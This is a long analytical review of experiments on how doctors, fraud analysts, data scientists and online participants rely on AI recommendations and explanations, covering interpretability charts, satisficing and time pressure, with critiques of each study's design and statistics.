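In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to read patient records on a computer and prescribe doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's suggested doses, or those doses with the five features that mattered most. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information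 shifted the dose.

The AI's suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those of doctors who saw only the record, and by 85 when it came with an explanation. The doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, so the explanation does not seem to have added time, although they may have read it instead of rereading the record. They rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely their doses matched the AI's.

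That last comparison has the same overlap problem. The researchers measured the AI's influence by how close each doctor's dose was to the AI's, so a doctor who would have chosen that dose alone looks just as influenced as one who changed her mind. This noise could hide a real link between ratings and influence.

The follow-up, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), removed this weakness by recording doses before and after the AI's advice. Nineteen doctors each treated six patients in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter playing the nurse. After the doctor had named the doses, a large screen showed the AI's doses and four explanations. The AI's advice was dangerous for two of the six patients. The group later published a safety study from the same kind of ward, *Safety of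 human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025).

Glasses with cameras recorded the doctors' fixations, the moments when the eyes stop scanning and rest on one place. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was dangerous and 704 when it was safe, so the doctors had evidently noticed something. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The average explanation drew 94 fixations with dangerous advice and 75 with safe advice, but 19 people are too few to confirm or rule out a difference. The explanations were identical in the safe and dangerous versions of each case, so the doctors may have had little to gain from studying them.

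The number of fixations had no strong correlation with the weight of advice, and usefulness ratings did not correlate with fixations on the explanations, so neither measure could replace another. The doctors gave their lowest rating, 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, to an explanation that listed the training examples with the most influence on the AI. Yet relative to its size on the screen, they looked at it more than at any other explanation, about six times as much as chance would predict. This explanation was heavy on text, which suggests that people look longer at things that are slow to read, whether or not they find them helpful.

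The glasses also recorded blinking. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and blinking, unlike pupil size, does not seem to depend on how bright the room is. The doctors blinked about 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, the monitor and the paper chart, and about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's displays. This may mean they concentrated less on the AI, but the difference may also come from the stage of the task rather than the screen, because they reached the AI screen only after examining the patient and choosing a dose.

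Some researchers ask people to think aloud, which might reveal why they look at something for a long time. Nagendran and colleagues decided against this because talking adds to cognitive load and can change how people approach the task. Their results give good reason not to treat a usefulness rating as evidence of influence. There is weaker support for the claim that attention and influence are unrelated, because a study of 19 doctors could easily miss a modest correlation.

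### Ways to make people hurry

In the examples so far, the only people with a reason to rush were the pathologists, who judged half of their images under a time limit, and participants in one group of conditions in Haduong and Smith's experiment. Researchers create time pressure in several ways that are not interchangeable.

With a hard cut-off, the task ends when time runs out. Participants cannot give something up in exchange for more time, so slow readers have to skip part of the reading. Some cases are left unfinished, and discarding them removes the hardest cases from the timed condition, which makes hurried people look better than they were. Counting them as errors makes hurried people look worse.

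A bonus for speed lets participants decide whether to hurry. In the cost-benefit account, it raises the cost of checking, but someone who cares more about being right can give up the money and check anyway. A visible timer may add pressure that the time limit alone would not, even when there is ample time, because people glance at it and some find it stressful.

Haduong and Smith combined a timer with a bonus. Participants normally earned 50 cents for each correct answer, but in the timed condition they earned it only if they answered within 30 seconds. After that, the timer counted into negative numbers and they could still answer, but a correct answer earned no more than a wrong one.

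In the untimed conditions, people took about 30 seconds on average, roughly the same as the time limit. Under the timer, the average fell to 20 seconds. The limit would have lowered the average even if it had shortened only the slow answers. For example, if half the untimed answers took 15 seconds and half took 45, cutting the slow ones to 30 would bring the average down to 22.5. The timer may also have rushed people more than the bonus required, since an answer after 20 seconds paid no more than one after 29. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to compare how the times were spread out in each condition. Asking people how rushed they felt would also help.

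Results are also harder to interpret when the same people do both timed and untimed cases, because habits from one part of a session can carry over into the next. This matters for the 2024 experiment on time pressure by Swaroop and colleagues.

### Participants who hurry through the study

Participants may hurry even in a study with no time limit. Many studies recruit online workers and pay them a fixed amount. Someone who gets $5 for a half-hour study earns $10 an hour, or $20 an hour by finishing in 15 minutes. If wrong answers don't reduce the payment, workers have an incentive to satisfice on the study itself, giving answers just good enough to get paid. Researchers who then add a timer are comparing people who are already hurrying with people who are hurrying a bit more, so they may underestimate the effect of time pressure.

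Attention checks catch people who click at random but not those who read just enough to pass. Haduong and Smith tried to create real stakes by deducting 80 cents for each wrong answer in one condition, but they also guaranteed everyone $20 an hour, which limited how much anyone could lose. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance when correct answers paid more, so studies with flat pay probably overestimate how often a professional with something at stake would accept wrong advice.

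Few studies in this area use professionals. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined used novices. A novice who accepts an AI's advice may be choosing sensibly, because she has no expertise to judge it with.

A study's task can mislead researchers as much as its participants can. A proxy task, such as predicting the AI's answer, replaces the decision that researchers care about. It is a convenient way to test whether an explanation is informative, but people need the explanation to do it, whereas someone making a decision can ignore the explanation and look at the case. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues warned about both proxy tasks and people's ratings of explanations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020).

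### The same analysts, a different result

Researchers showed how much the set-up matters by repeating an experiment under more realistic conditions. In the original 2021 study, Jesus and colleagues gave three professional fraud analysts real card transactions from an online shop and found that explanations made the analysts' decisions more accurate. They had picked the transactions so that half were fraudulent, and they treated every error as equally serious.

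Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, went back to the same three analysts with new transactions. "Application-grounded" means that the experiment uses the real task, real data and the people who do the work. Only 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the shop's normal flow of cases for review. The analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they would at work, and the researchers scored decisions in money:

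regret = 1 − (revenue earned ÷ revenue possible with perfect decisions).

With the values the researchers chose, blocking a genuine $100 order cost the shop $80 in present and future sales, and approving a fraudulent one cost $300. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally. Once the analysts saw the AI's fraud score, their accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, but regret barely changed, because they blocked fewer genuine orders without catching more fraud.

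Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy or regret. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per case, and another feature-attribution method by about 14, in a job where speed matters. The analysts still felt more confident in their decisions and thought they had better information. When the researchers replaced the explanations with randomly chosen features, the analysts' confidence fell, but their regret stayed about the same.

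The comparison of times is less reliable than it looks because all three analysts went through the conditions in the same order. There were too few of them to give each condition to a separate group. Among the explanations, SHAP came first and the useless ones came last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore that part of the screen. The study has stronger evidence for its central point, that the apparent benefit of explanations disappeared when the same people used the same explanation methods on a more realistic set of cases and errors were counted more realistically.

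Experiments like this are hard to arrange, and researchers have similar trouble finding participants for the healthcare studies. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies in their review had 16 participants or fewer. Clinicians in several studies said time pressure affected whether they wanted an explanation, but only one of the 82 studies specifically examined how explanations would fit into users' workflow.

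## Do interpretability tools help data scientists understand a model?

Data scientists should benefit most from interpretability tools because they know how models work. The studies in this section all showed explanations to data scientists. The researchers set no time limits, so participants who rushed did so on their own.

### Missed errors and misread charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists at a large technology company what problems they run into at work. They then planted those problems in a set of 1994 US census records and trained models on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One common problem is missing values that someone has filled in with the average. To imitate it, the researchers set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which produced a spike at 38 in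 the chart for age.

Eleven data scientists from the company explored the data with either a GAM or SHAP and answered questions that touched on each problem. Four found something odd about the spike. Three noticed that the records listed education twice under different names, which splits its importance between two bars and makes each look minor. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same kind of job. On average, they found fewer than three of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

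The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, who saw the charts but could not explore the data themselves. About half saw altered charts, in which the least important features appeared as the most important and vice versa. These people had less confidence in the model, so they were paying some attention to the charts. But the researchers found no difference between the two groups in how many people voiced suspicions, or in how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all respondents rated its readiness above the neutral point.

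Many participants did not know what the charts measured. Each chart had an axis showing the score that the tool gives a feature, but only 5.6% could describe that axis accurately on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% on each of the other two charts. About half misunderstood it completely, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. Describing the axis is a demanding test, though, because a person can rank bars by length without being able to define their units. People with GAM charts answered factual questions about them more accurately than people with SHAP charts, and reported a lower workload.

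The 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group working without an interpretability tool. Its results are good evidence that practitioners misread the tools' charts and trust them too easily, but they don't show whether the same people would have understood the model any better without the tools.

### What a ranking of features hides

Even a reader who knows what the axis means can take too much from a global feature importance chart. With SHAP, the software usually computes the length of each bar as

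importance of feature j = (1/n) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|,

where φᵢⱼ is the score of feature j in case i and n is the number of cases. Suppose one feature moves every prediction by 0.2, and another moves one prediction in ten by 2 and leaves the rest alone. Both average 0.2, so their bars are equally long, although the second feature is irrelevant to most people and decisive for a few.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers with experience of interpretability tools. All ten used this chart somewhere in their work, and some brought up its weaknesses themselves. Seven of the ten then took part in a second study. They first saw the usual chart for a model, together with more detailed plots, and described what the model had learned. They then saw three more rankings of the same features and reconsidered their answers. The new rankings used

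- the range, which is a feature's highest score minus its lowest
- the typical range, which is the 95th percentile minus the 5th and so leaves out extreme cases
- the share of cases in which the feature is among the three most influential.

Features could rank very differently by average score than by how often they were among a person's top three. In a model of the census data, capital gains (profits from selling assets) ranked third by average score but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked had a lower average score (0.43, against 0.73 for capital gains) but were in the top three for 34%.

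With the usual chart, most developers described the model using only a few of the top features, typically three to five. The plots beside it already showed how each feature's scores varied from case to case, but people still settled on the simple account. The extra rankings made them hesitate. Five of the seven looked for features on which the rankings differed, or said they would. One worked out that a few extreme cases were pulling capital gains up the chart. In a medical dataset, another found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which suggested missing or mistyped values.

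The study's design weakens this evidence. Everyone saw the rankings in the same order, and being asked the same question twice can make people doubt their first answer regardless of what they are shown. Okeson and colleagues also did not score the answers, so the study shows that people became less certain but not whether they became more accurate. The developers' most common worry was time. One said that people in industry are often "really strapped for time" and might not look at the extra charts.

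### Practitioners with and without tools

In their 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues added the comparison that the 2020 study lacked. They reused the census data with the false ages and the duplicate education column. The 119 participants had worked with machine learning for 40 months on average. Each received an online notebook (a document that combines text, code and results) in one of five set-ups.

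The control group had a trained model and no ready-made explanations. Two groups had static charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. Two more had interactive dashboards, in which users can filter the data, edit a person's details and watch the prediction change. One used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with the GAM, and the other used Google's What-If Tool with the model that SHAP explained.

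Participants answered five multiple-choice questions:

- which feature they would drop if they had to
- which age range was most likely to have a high income
- what the model predicted for one person, and why
- why the model had misclassified another person
- which change would flip a third person's prediction.

Each question had five options, two of them correct. One correct option gave the full reasoning, and the other was easy to reach by a common shortcut. Of the three wrong options, one was tempting because it matched whatever stood out most on the chart, another was tempting because it matched a common belief about income, and the third had no special appeal. In the question about one person's prediction, for example, the features that raised the prediction outweighed those that lowered it, so the correct answer was a high income. A participant might choose a low income because the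 chart's starting value was strongly negative, or because the person had never married.

| Group | People | Minutes for the five questions | Workload (NASA-TLX, 1–7) | Hints opened (0–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.65 | 4.16 | 3.08 | 59.2% |
| GAM charts | 24 | 3.90 | 3.29 | 1.42 | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 4.63 | 3.49 | 1.48 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.25 | 4.47 | 3.18 | 40.9% |
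| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.64 | 4.72 | 3.52 | 41.7% |

All four groups with tools were much faster than the control group and significantly less accurate. Kaur and colleagues describe them as 17% less accurate, but the gap is 17 percentage points: about 42% of answers were correct with tools and about 59% without. In relative terms, people with tools gave more than a quarter fewer correct answers, or about two right instead of three on a test of five questions.

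### Satisficing and "surviving"

People spent no longer with the dashboards than with the static charts, answered no more accurately and reported a heavier workload. The researchers had expected the static charts to make people satisfice, and the dashboards to keep them exploring for longer and lead to better answers with little effort.

Participants' comments suggest two reasons for stopping early. Those with static charts felt they had understood everything quickly and the charts agreed with common sense. Those with dashboards complained that the tools were hard to use. One described "a ton of colors + words + toggles", and another said a small change took too many clicks. Kaur and colleagues call the first pattern satisficing and the second "surviving", in which people settle for a quick answer so they can stop using a tiring tool.

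Surviving may itself be a kind of satisficing, in which a confusing dashboard lowers people's standard of good enough. The distinction between the two still matters to a designer. On the cost-benefit account, people with dashboards thought looking again would take too much effort, so a simpler layout might help them. People with static charts saw no reason to look again, and even easier charts would not give them one. However, the evidence for two separate patterns consists of workload ratings and written comments. Nobody recorded when people stopped looking or what they had seen by then.

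The dashboard groups combined little time with high effort even though they had no deadline. One would expect the same combination in urgent work, which the researchers had decided not to test. The groups' results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a practitioner really is short of time.

In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, interactive dashboards raised workload, but accuracy was about 41% with dashboards and 43% with static charts, a difference too small to show that interactivity made answers worse. The experiment also tested two crowded products, and one participant found the dashboard's interface buggy, so the results may not apply to simpler interactive tools, such as one with a single slider for age. This evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that interactivity can do more harm than good. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026)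 cites a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues as evidence that interactive explanations can improve understanding, though not necessarily people's judgement of when to trust them.

### Reading charts and making them

The experiment compared people who received explanations with a control group who could also get explanations but had to fetch or build them. The control group's hints included code for a feature importance ranking and a link to software that explains single predictions. They also included code for partial dependence values, but its output was a raw list of numbers that participants had to plot themselves. For the question about one person's prediction, the hint contained the same kind of chart that other groups saw beside the question.

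The control group spent some of its average 19.65 minutes reading documentation and writing code, and it is unknown how much time was left for thinking about the model. "Five times faster" therefore accurately describes how long people took, but it doesn't measure how much less they thought. The control group's times also had a standard deviation of 17.3 minutes, nearly as large as the average, so a few very long sessions may account for much of the difference.

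The extra work may also be why the control group did better. To plot income against age, a person has to decide what to plot, and may notice the spike at 38 along the way. Kaur and colleagues suggest that reading documentation and writing code kept people invested enough to look carefully at the results. But spending more time on the questions could have the same effect. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving one group ready-made charts and asking the other to code the same charts, then giving both groups equal time to study the finished charts before answering. If the coding group still did better, making the charts would seem to help in itself; if the gap disappeared, the extra time would be the likely cause.

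The researchers also meant the control condition to be the hardest of the five, and gave its participants these hints partly to keep them from giving up. If the least determined participants quit anyway, those who stayed would have been unusually persistent.

### How much of the gap is satisficing?

Because two of the five options were correct, someone clicking at random would score 40% on average. The groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%. Kaur and colleagues treat the large number of plausible answers as a sign of satisficing, but they counted three of the five options as plausible, so random clicking would also produce many plausible answers.

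Combining the accuracy scores with the researchers' counts of each type of answer shows where the errors went.

| Group | Correct | Tempting but wrong | Wrong, with no special appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| GAM charts | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 38% | 19% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 41% | 45% | 15% |
| What-If Tool | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| Random clicking (expected) | 40% | 40% | 20% |

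Together, the groups with tools gave correct answers about 17 percentage points less often than the control group. Tempting wrong answers account for about 7 of those points, and wrong answers with no special appeal account for the rest, which is more than half of the gap. A reader who stops at the first explanation that makes sense should choose the tempting answers, so satisficing when reading the charts probably explains only part of the gap.

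Some participants may have satisficed on the study itself, since everyone who finished received a $25 gift card regardless of how many questions they got right. Others may have studied the charts and still not understood them, like many of the people in the 2020 survey. The satisficing explanation fits the GAM group best. They chose the unappealing answer only half as often as random clicking would predict, so they had evidently learned something from the charts, but they chose tempting wrong answers more often than any other group.

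Even this breakdown depends on which options the researchers thought would be tempting, which they based on their own assumptions about income and on pilot studies with practitioners. Less tempting options would probably have lowered the error rates in every group. The options that matched the most striking part of a chart may also have put people with charts at a disadvantage, because people without charts could not be misled in that way.

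Kaur and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Bounded rationality is abstract, and time, workload and hints are only indirect signs of it. The time people spent exploring the data before each question was especially hard to record. The high workload with dashboards may have come partly from the study's setup. Practitioners normally work with their own tools and don't answer multiple-choice questions. A different task or substantial rewards for accuracy might change the results.

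The results still pose a serious problem for toolmakers. Ready-made charts saved practitioners much time, and the static ones also saved effort, but people who used ready-made charts knew less about the model at the end than people who had to work for their explanations. The dashboards added effort without improving the answers. The experiment does not establish that charts themselves damage understanding, or that satisficing caused most of the errors.

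### Would a less convenient tool work better?

Kaur and colleagues also suggest that tools should perhaps be a little harder to use. People who rated their set-up as more usable reported less effort and opened fewer hints. People who gave more correct answers tended to be less confident in those answers (a correlation of −0.25) and in the set-up (−0.28), and to suspect more errors in the data (0.30). These correlations are weak, since each pair of measures shares between 6% and 9% of its variation (the correlation squared).

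The evidence on usability is weaker still. Participants who gave lower usability ratings tended to give slightly more correct answers of the shortcut kind, but usability explained only about 2% of the variation in those answers. They also tended to give more wrong answers of the kind that matched common beliefs about income, and usability explained about 6% of the variation in those. The group averages are no more encouraging, since participants found the dashboards the least usable set-ups and the two dashboard groups had the lowest scores.

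The correlations also pool all five groups. Control participants were less confident and more accurate than the others, so confidence and accuracy would be negatively correlated across the whole sample even if they were unrelated within each group. Someone who examines the data closely will probably both spot errors and answer well, so close examination may explain both the suspicion and the score. The researchers offer these findings as ideas for later experiments, and they don't justify making a tool worse on purpose.

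### Experience and expertise

In the 2024 study, neither practice in machine learning nor familiarity with interpretability tools predicted whether participants would satisfice. Those who had spent more hours with the tools chose the visually tempting wrong answer slightly less often, but this experience explained only about 9% of the variation.

In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people with more experience of machine learning were clearly better at reading the charts and less willing to deploy the model. The results may differ because the 2020 survey asked for facts that a reader can take straight from the chart, such as the third most important feature, while most of the 2024 questions required people to reason about what the chart implied. Experience may help people read a chart correctly without making them investigate further.

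Naqvi and colleagues watched 12 experts and 11 novices think aloud while exploring the Titanic data with SHAP, in sessions that averaged 68 minutes. "Expert" is relative here, because nobody was over 30 and the researchers grouped people mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge, with interviews as a check.

Novices and experts each spent about a third of the session on the SHAP charts. Novices went through the charts one by one, asked what the colours and axes meant, and returned to the charts before answering questions. They tended to assume that SHAP described the model correctly. Experts started from their own hypotheses about the data, studied one chart of each type and skimmed the similar ones. Many stopped consulting particular charts once they felt they knew enough. They trusted SHAP less, partly because they could not see how it calculated its scores, and several blamed it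 for faults in the data or the model. So the experts satisficed too, though they were more likely to settle for their own first explanation than for the one SHAP gave.

On ten questions at the end, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this to the novices' more thorough reading. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because it amounts to less than one question and individual scores in both groups typically varied by about 17 points around the average. The observations of how people worked are more informative than the scores, but participants knew that a researcher was watching and had to explain themselves as they went, which probably discouraged skimming. The study also had no group without SHAP, so it cannot confirm or refute the main result of 2024.

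How these participants were recruited is relevant to the earlier experiment. Naqvi and colleagues first advertised on LinkedIn and on Reddit forums about machine learning, and received 400 responses with high scores on the knowledge test. In interviews, they found that most of these people knew far less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. They excluded them and recruited again through newsletters, professional groups and trusted contacts.

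The 2024 experiment also advertised on Reddit and other public platforms, and its participants rated their own experience. The researchers removed seven people for spam-like answers, and there is no evidence that impostors took part. If any did, they would have pulled scores towards 40%, the score expected from guessing. They could not have created the gap between the control group and the rest if they were spread evenly across the five groups, but they could have widened it if they were quicker to abandon the condition that required code.

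## What does time pressure change?

The data scientists who skimmed their charts had no deadline, so their behaviour can't show how a deadline affects checking. The cost-benefit account predicts that people under a deadline will check less and accept wrong advice more often, because they have less time to spare. Experiments with real time limits support this only in part. In some, people relied on an AI more when they were rushed, but in another they followed it more when they had longer to think.

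Nearly all of these experiments test the effect of advice. Participants often saw an explanation too, but the researchers usually gave one to everyone who got advice, so its effect can't be separated from that of the advice.

### Prescribing for aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to choose medicines for a series of sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One alien is thirsty and vomiting and has bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Two of its rules are that brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and that an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needs tranquilizers. Vitamins would also work, but they are second best because they address fewer of the symptoms.

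The AI recommended a medicine and gave a one-line explanation naming the symptom in the middle of the chain (here, low blood pressure). A participant could look up that symptom in the rules and confirm that tranquilizers were a correct medicine. Confirming that they were the best one required checking the other rules too.

Participants scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for a correct but second-best one and 0 for a wrong one. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. The researchers counted both second-best and wrong recommendations as chances to over-rely, so their measure of over-reliance includes people who satisficed by checking that the AI's medicine worked and looking no further.

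Some participants had no AI, some worked advice-first, and some worked answer-first. In a fourth, mixed group, each alien was randomly assigned one of these three conditions. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One counted down the whole work period, and the other gave a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange and then red as time ran out. In the answer-first order, participants then had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. Nothing happened if they took longer. People without timers also worked for a fixed period and had to treat as many aliens as they could, so the experiments compare working with and without a visible clock.

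### Habits that outlast the timer

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers on in every other shift. Over-reliance in the advice-first group was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

The researchers then noticed that people who began without a timer worked slowly in that first shift. After a timed shift, they kept up the faster pace in their next untimed one. This carry-over makes the timed and untimed conditions look more similar than they are.

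The second experiment makes it less likely that practice explains the faster pace. Both experiments lasted 20 minutes, so people had the same amount of time to practise, but in the second each person worked either with or without timers throughout. Timed people in the advice-first groups took about as long per alien in both experiments, 39 seconds in the first and 41 in the second. Untimed answers took 48 seconds in the first experiment and 76 in the second. The most likely reason untimed answers were faster in the first experiment is that everyone in it had already worked with a timer or soon would. However, this compares different groups of people, and the short shifts of the first experiment may themselves have encouraged hurrying.

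Over-reliance followed a similar pattern. People's over-reliance in their first shift predicted their over-reliance in the other three if the first shift was timed (59 people), but not if it was untimed (41 people). Because these groups are small, this is weaker evidence than the response times.

### More over-reliance, similar accuracy

The second experiment had 316 participants, with about 46 in each group that received advice and fewer in those that did not.

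| Group | Seconds per alien, untimed | Seconds per alien, timed | Score, untimed | Score, timed | Over-reliance, untimed | Over-reliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice-first | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Answer-first | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed | 76 | 54 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% | 44% |

This time, over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points under the timer when the advice came first (p = 0.008). But the average score fell by only 0.03, and the three groups with advice scored about the same under the timer.

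The two results are compatible. The AI's advice was wrong or second best for 40% of the aliens, so an 18-percentage-point rise in over-reliance affects about 7% of all answers. People lose at most half a point by following second-best advice and one point by following wrong advice. The rise could therefore have lowered the average score by at most 0.07 points, and rushed people may have offset some of this loss by also accepting good advice more often.

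They also treated many more aliens. At 41 seconds each, a person treats about 29 in 20 minutes and earns roughly 22 points. At 76 seconds each, a person treats about 16 and earns roughly 12 points. Relying on the AI was therefore a good strategy for anyone who wanted to help as many aliens as possible. Trading accuracy for speed in this way would be bad in a hospital where one wrong prescription could outweigh several correct ones.

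Some of the extra over-reliance may be coincidence. People without AI scored 0.51 with the timer and 0.66 without it, so rushed people would probably have picked the AI's second-best or wrong medicine more often even without seeing its advice. The researchers did not subtract this baseline. But coincidence is unlikely to account for the full 18-point rise, because answer-first participants must also have made more of these mistakes, and their over-reliance rose by only 8 points.

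Swaroop and colleagues conclude that time pressure changes the trade-off between the advice-first and answer-first orders. Under the timer, advice-first participants were faster than answer-first participants but over-relied more (59% against 44%, p = 0.04). Without the timer, the researchers found no clear difference in speed or over-reliance. The speed result is more convincing. The claim about over-reliance depends on whether the timer increased it more in the advice-first order (18 points) than in the answer-first order (8 points). The 10-point difference between these increases has a standard error of about 8.5 points, calculated from the standard errors the researchers report, so it could easily be chance. There is good evidence that the timer raised over-reliance in the advice-first order, but only weak evidence that the answer-first order protected people from it.

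Without timers, people in the mixed group over-relied on the advice in advice-first cases more than people who got advice-first help with every alien (p = 0.001). Other researchers had already found this scarcity effect, in which people rely more on advice they get less often. The effect disappeared under the timer. The researchers suggest that time pressure had already raised over-reliance in the advice-first group, so scarcity made little further difference.

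Each person's over-reliance was also fairly stable over time. People who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, with or without timers. Questionnaires on personality and enjoyment of thinking did not significantly predict who over-relied. Averages under time pressure may therefore combine people who barely change with people who leave most of the decision to the AI.

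### Adding an explanation to the time limit

In these experiments, everyone who got advice also got the explanation. Among the researchers discussed here, only Haduong and Smith varied both the explanation and the time pressure. Of their 302 participants, 99 saw only advice on whether a hotel review was genuine. For another 102, the software also highlighted the words that LIME scored as pushing the prediction one way or the other. The remaining 101 also read a short text by ChatGPT.

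Everyone judged some reviews under ordinary conditions, some with a penalty for mistakes and some with the 30-second timer, in random order.

Time pressure hurt the group with generated text most. Without a time limit, those participants were better than the others at both switching to correct advice and keeping their own correct answers. Both measures fell significantly under time pressure (corrected p = 0.028 and 0.009). They also fell in the group with highlighted words, but not significantly.

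The researchers suggest that anxious participants relied on the AI more. One participant reported accepting the AI's answer whenever the timer was on, and checking for typos and missing punctuation when it was off. But if people had simply followed the AI more, they would have switched to right advice more often. Instead, they took good advice less often and bad advice more often, which looks more like they became less able to tell the two apart.

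These explanations gave people little basis for judging whether the AI's advice was right. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain in fewer than 50 words why a review was genuine or deceptive, depending on the AI's answer, so the same review could get a fluent argument for either label. The highlights came from a real model, but they marked words such as "is" as signs of a genuine review, while participants were looking for typos and odd punctuation. The researchers had also chosen the reviews so that the advice was right for only half of them, although their model was 86% accurate on the full test set, so following every recommendation would have been no better than guessing at random.

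Differences between the groups should be interpreted with caution, because the researchers tested the effect of time pressure separately in each group and did not test whether it was larger in one than in another. A fall can be significant in one group and non-significant in another even when the effects are about the same size. The group with generated text also started higher, so it had further to fall. Time pressure seems to have removed that group's advantage without making generated text worse than no explanation.

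The paper's results are also inconsistent. In direct comparisons, people with generated text were more accurate overall than people in the other two groups. But in a regression that enters the three kinds of explanation as a single variable, explanation is negatively associated with accuracy. The appendix lists the same accuracy figures for all three groups, probably because of a copying error.

The researchers may also have underestimated the timer's effect, because each person worked under all three kinds of pressure. Someone who began with the timer may have kept hurrying afterwards, as the alien doctors did, which would make the ordinary condition look more like the timed one. Random ordering spreads this carry-over across conditions but doesn't remove it.

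In the condition with a penalty for mistakes, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on their final one. Yet they kept their correct answers less often than under ordinary conditions when they were given generated text (corrected p = 0.016), and somewhat less often when they were given advice alone. Extra time on its own didn't lead them to use the advice better.

### Which step the limit cuts short

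People who answer a question before seeing advice make two decisions, and a time limit can apply to either. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to study a problem before giving a first answer and how long they then had to consider the AI's suggestion. One task tested spatial reasoning and the other asked people to estimate a count.

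People were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. The effect of the time allowed for the first answer depended on the task. People tended to stick with their first answer.

Time pressure can cause people to use an AI too little as well as too much. To change an answer, a person has to take in the AI's suggestion, compare it with what she saw and decide that she was wrong, but she can keep her answer without doing anything. If she has little time to revise it, she is therefore more likely to keep it, even when the AI is right.

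Later results from the answer-first order only partly agree. When Swaroop and colleagues gave people a recommended 20 seconds for the second step, over-reliance rose slightly. But they had also put the first step under time pressure, and people who rush their first answer have less reason to defend it, so the design can't separate the effects of pressure on the two steps. Haduong and Smith found that rushed people switched to right advice less often, as Cao and colleagues' results suggest. But rushed people also gave up right answers more often, which a tendency to stick with the first answer can't explain.

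### Doctors deciding who gets intensive care

The remaining experiments used clinicians. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 doctors in Vienna were given the paper records of 59 critically ill patients. The doctors had to imagine that intensive care was short of beds, as it was in the pandemic. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival, saw an AI's estimate, revised their own and decided whether to admit the patient.

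The AI estimates were the same with or without an explanation, which was a chart of the factors that had supposedly mattered most. Each doctor saw the chart for about half of the patients, chosen at random. The doctors believed that the estimates with a chart came from a separate AI system.

The explanation made no detectable difference to how far the doctors moved towards the AI's estimate (median weight of advice 0.31 with it and 0.35 without, p = 0.115). The researchers planned the study to detect a difference of 0.2, so they could have missed a much smaller one. These medians describe few of the individual decisions, because in 30% of cases the doctors didn't change their estimate at all, and in the rest they typically moved halfway towards the AI's.

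Months later, the doctors who still remembered the two systems gave the one with explanations a median trust rating of 7 out of 10 and the other a 4. In their dosing experiment, Nagendran and colleagues also found that explanations barely changed how much advice influenced doctors. The Viennese doctors had a fair idea of how much the AI influenced them overall, since their own ratings of its influence correlated strongly with their median weight of advice (0.81).

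The study does not establish that rushed doctors ignore explanations, because the researchers had filled the chart explaining the AI's estimate with randomly generated values and some invented factors. Even a doctor who studied the chart closely could not have learned why the AI had given its estimate, and several doctors questioned what they saw. The study therefore could not show whether a good explanation would have led doctors to give the AI's advice more weight.

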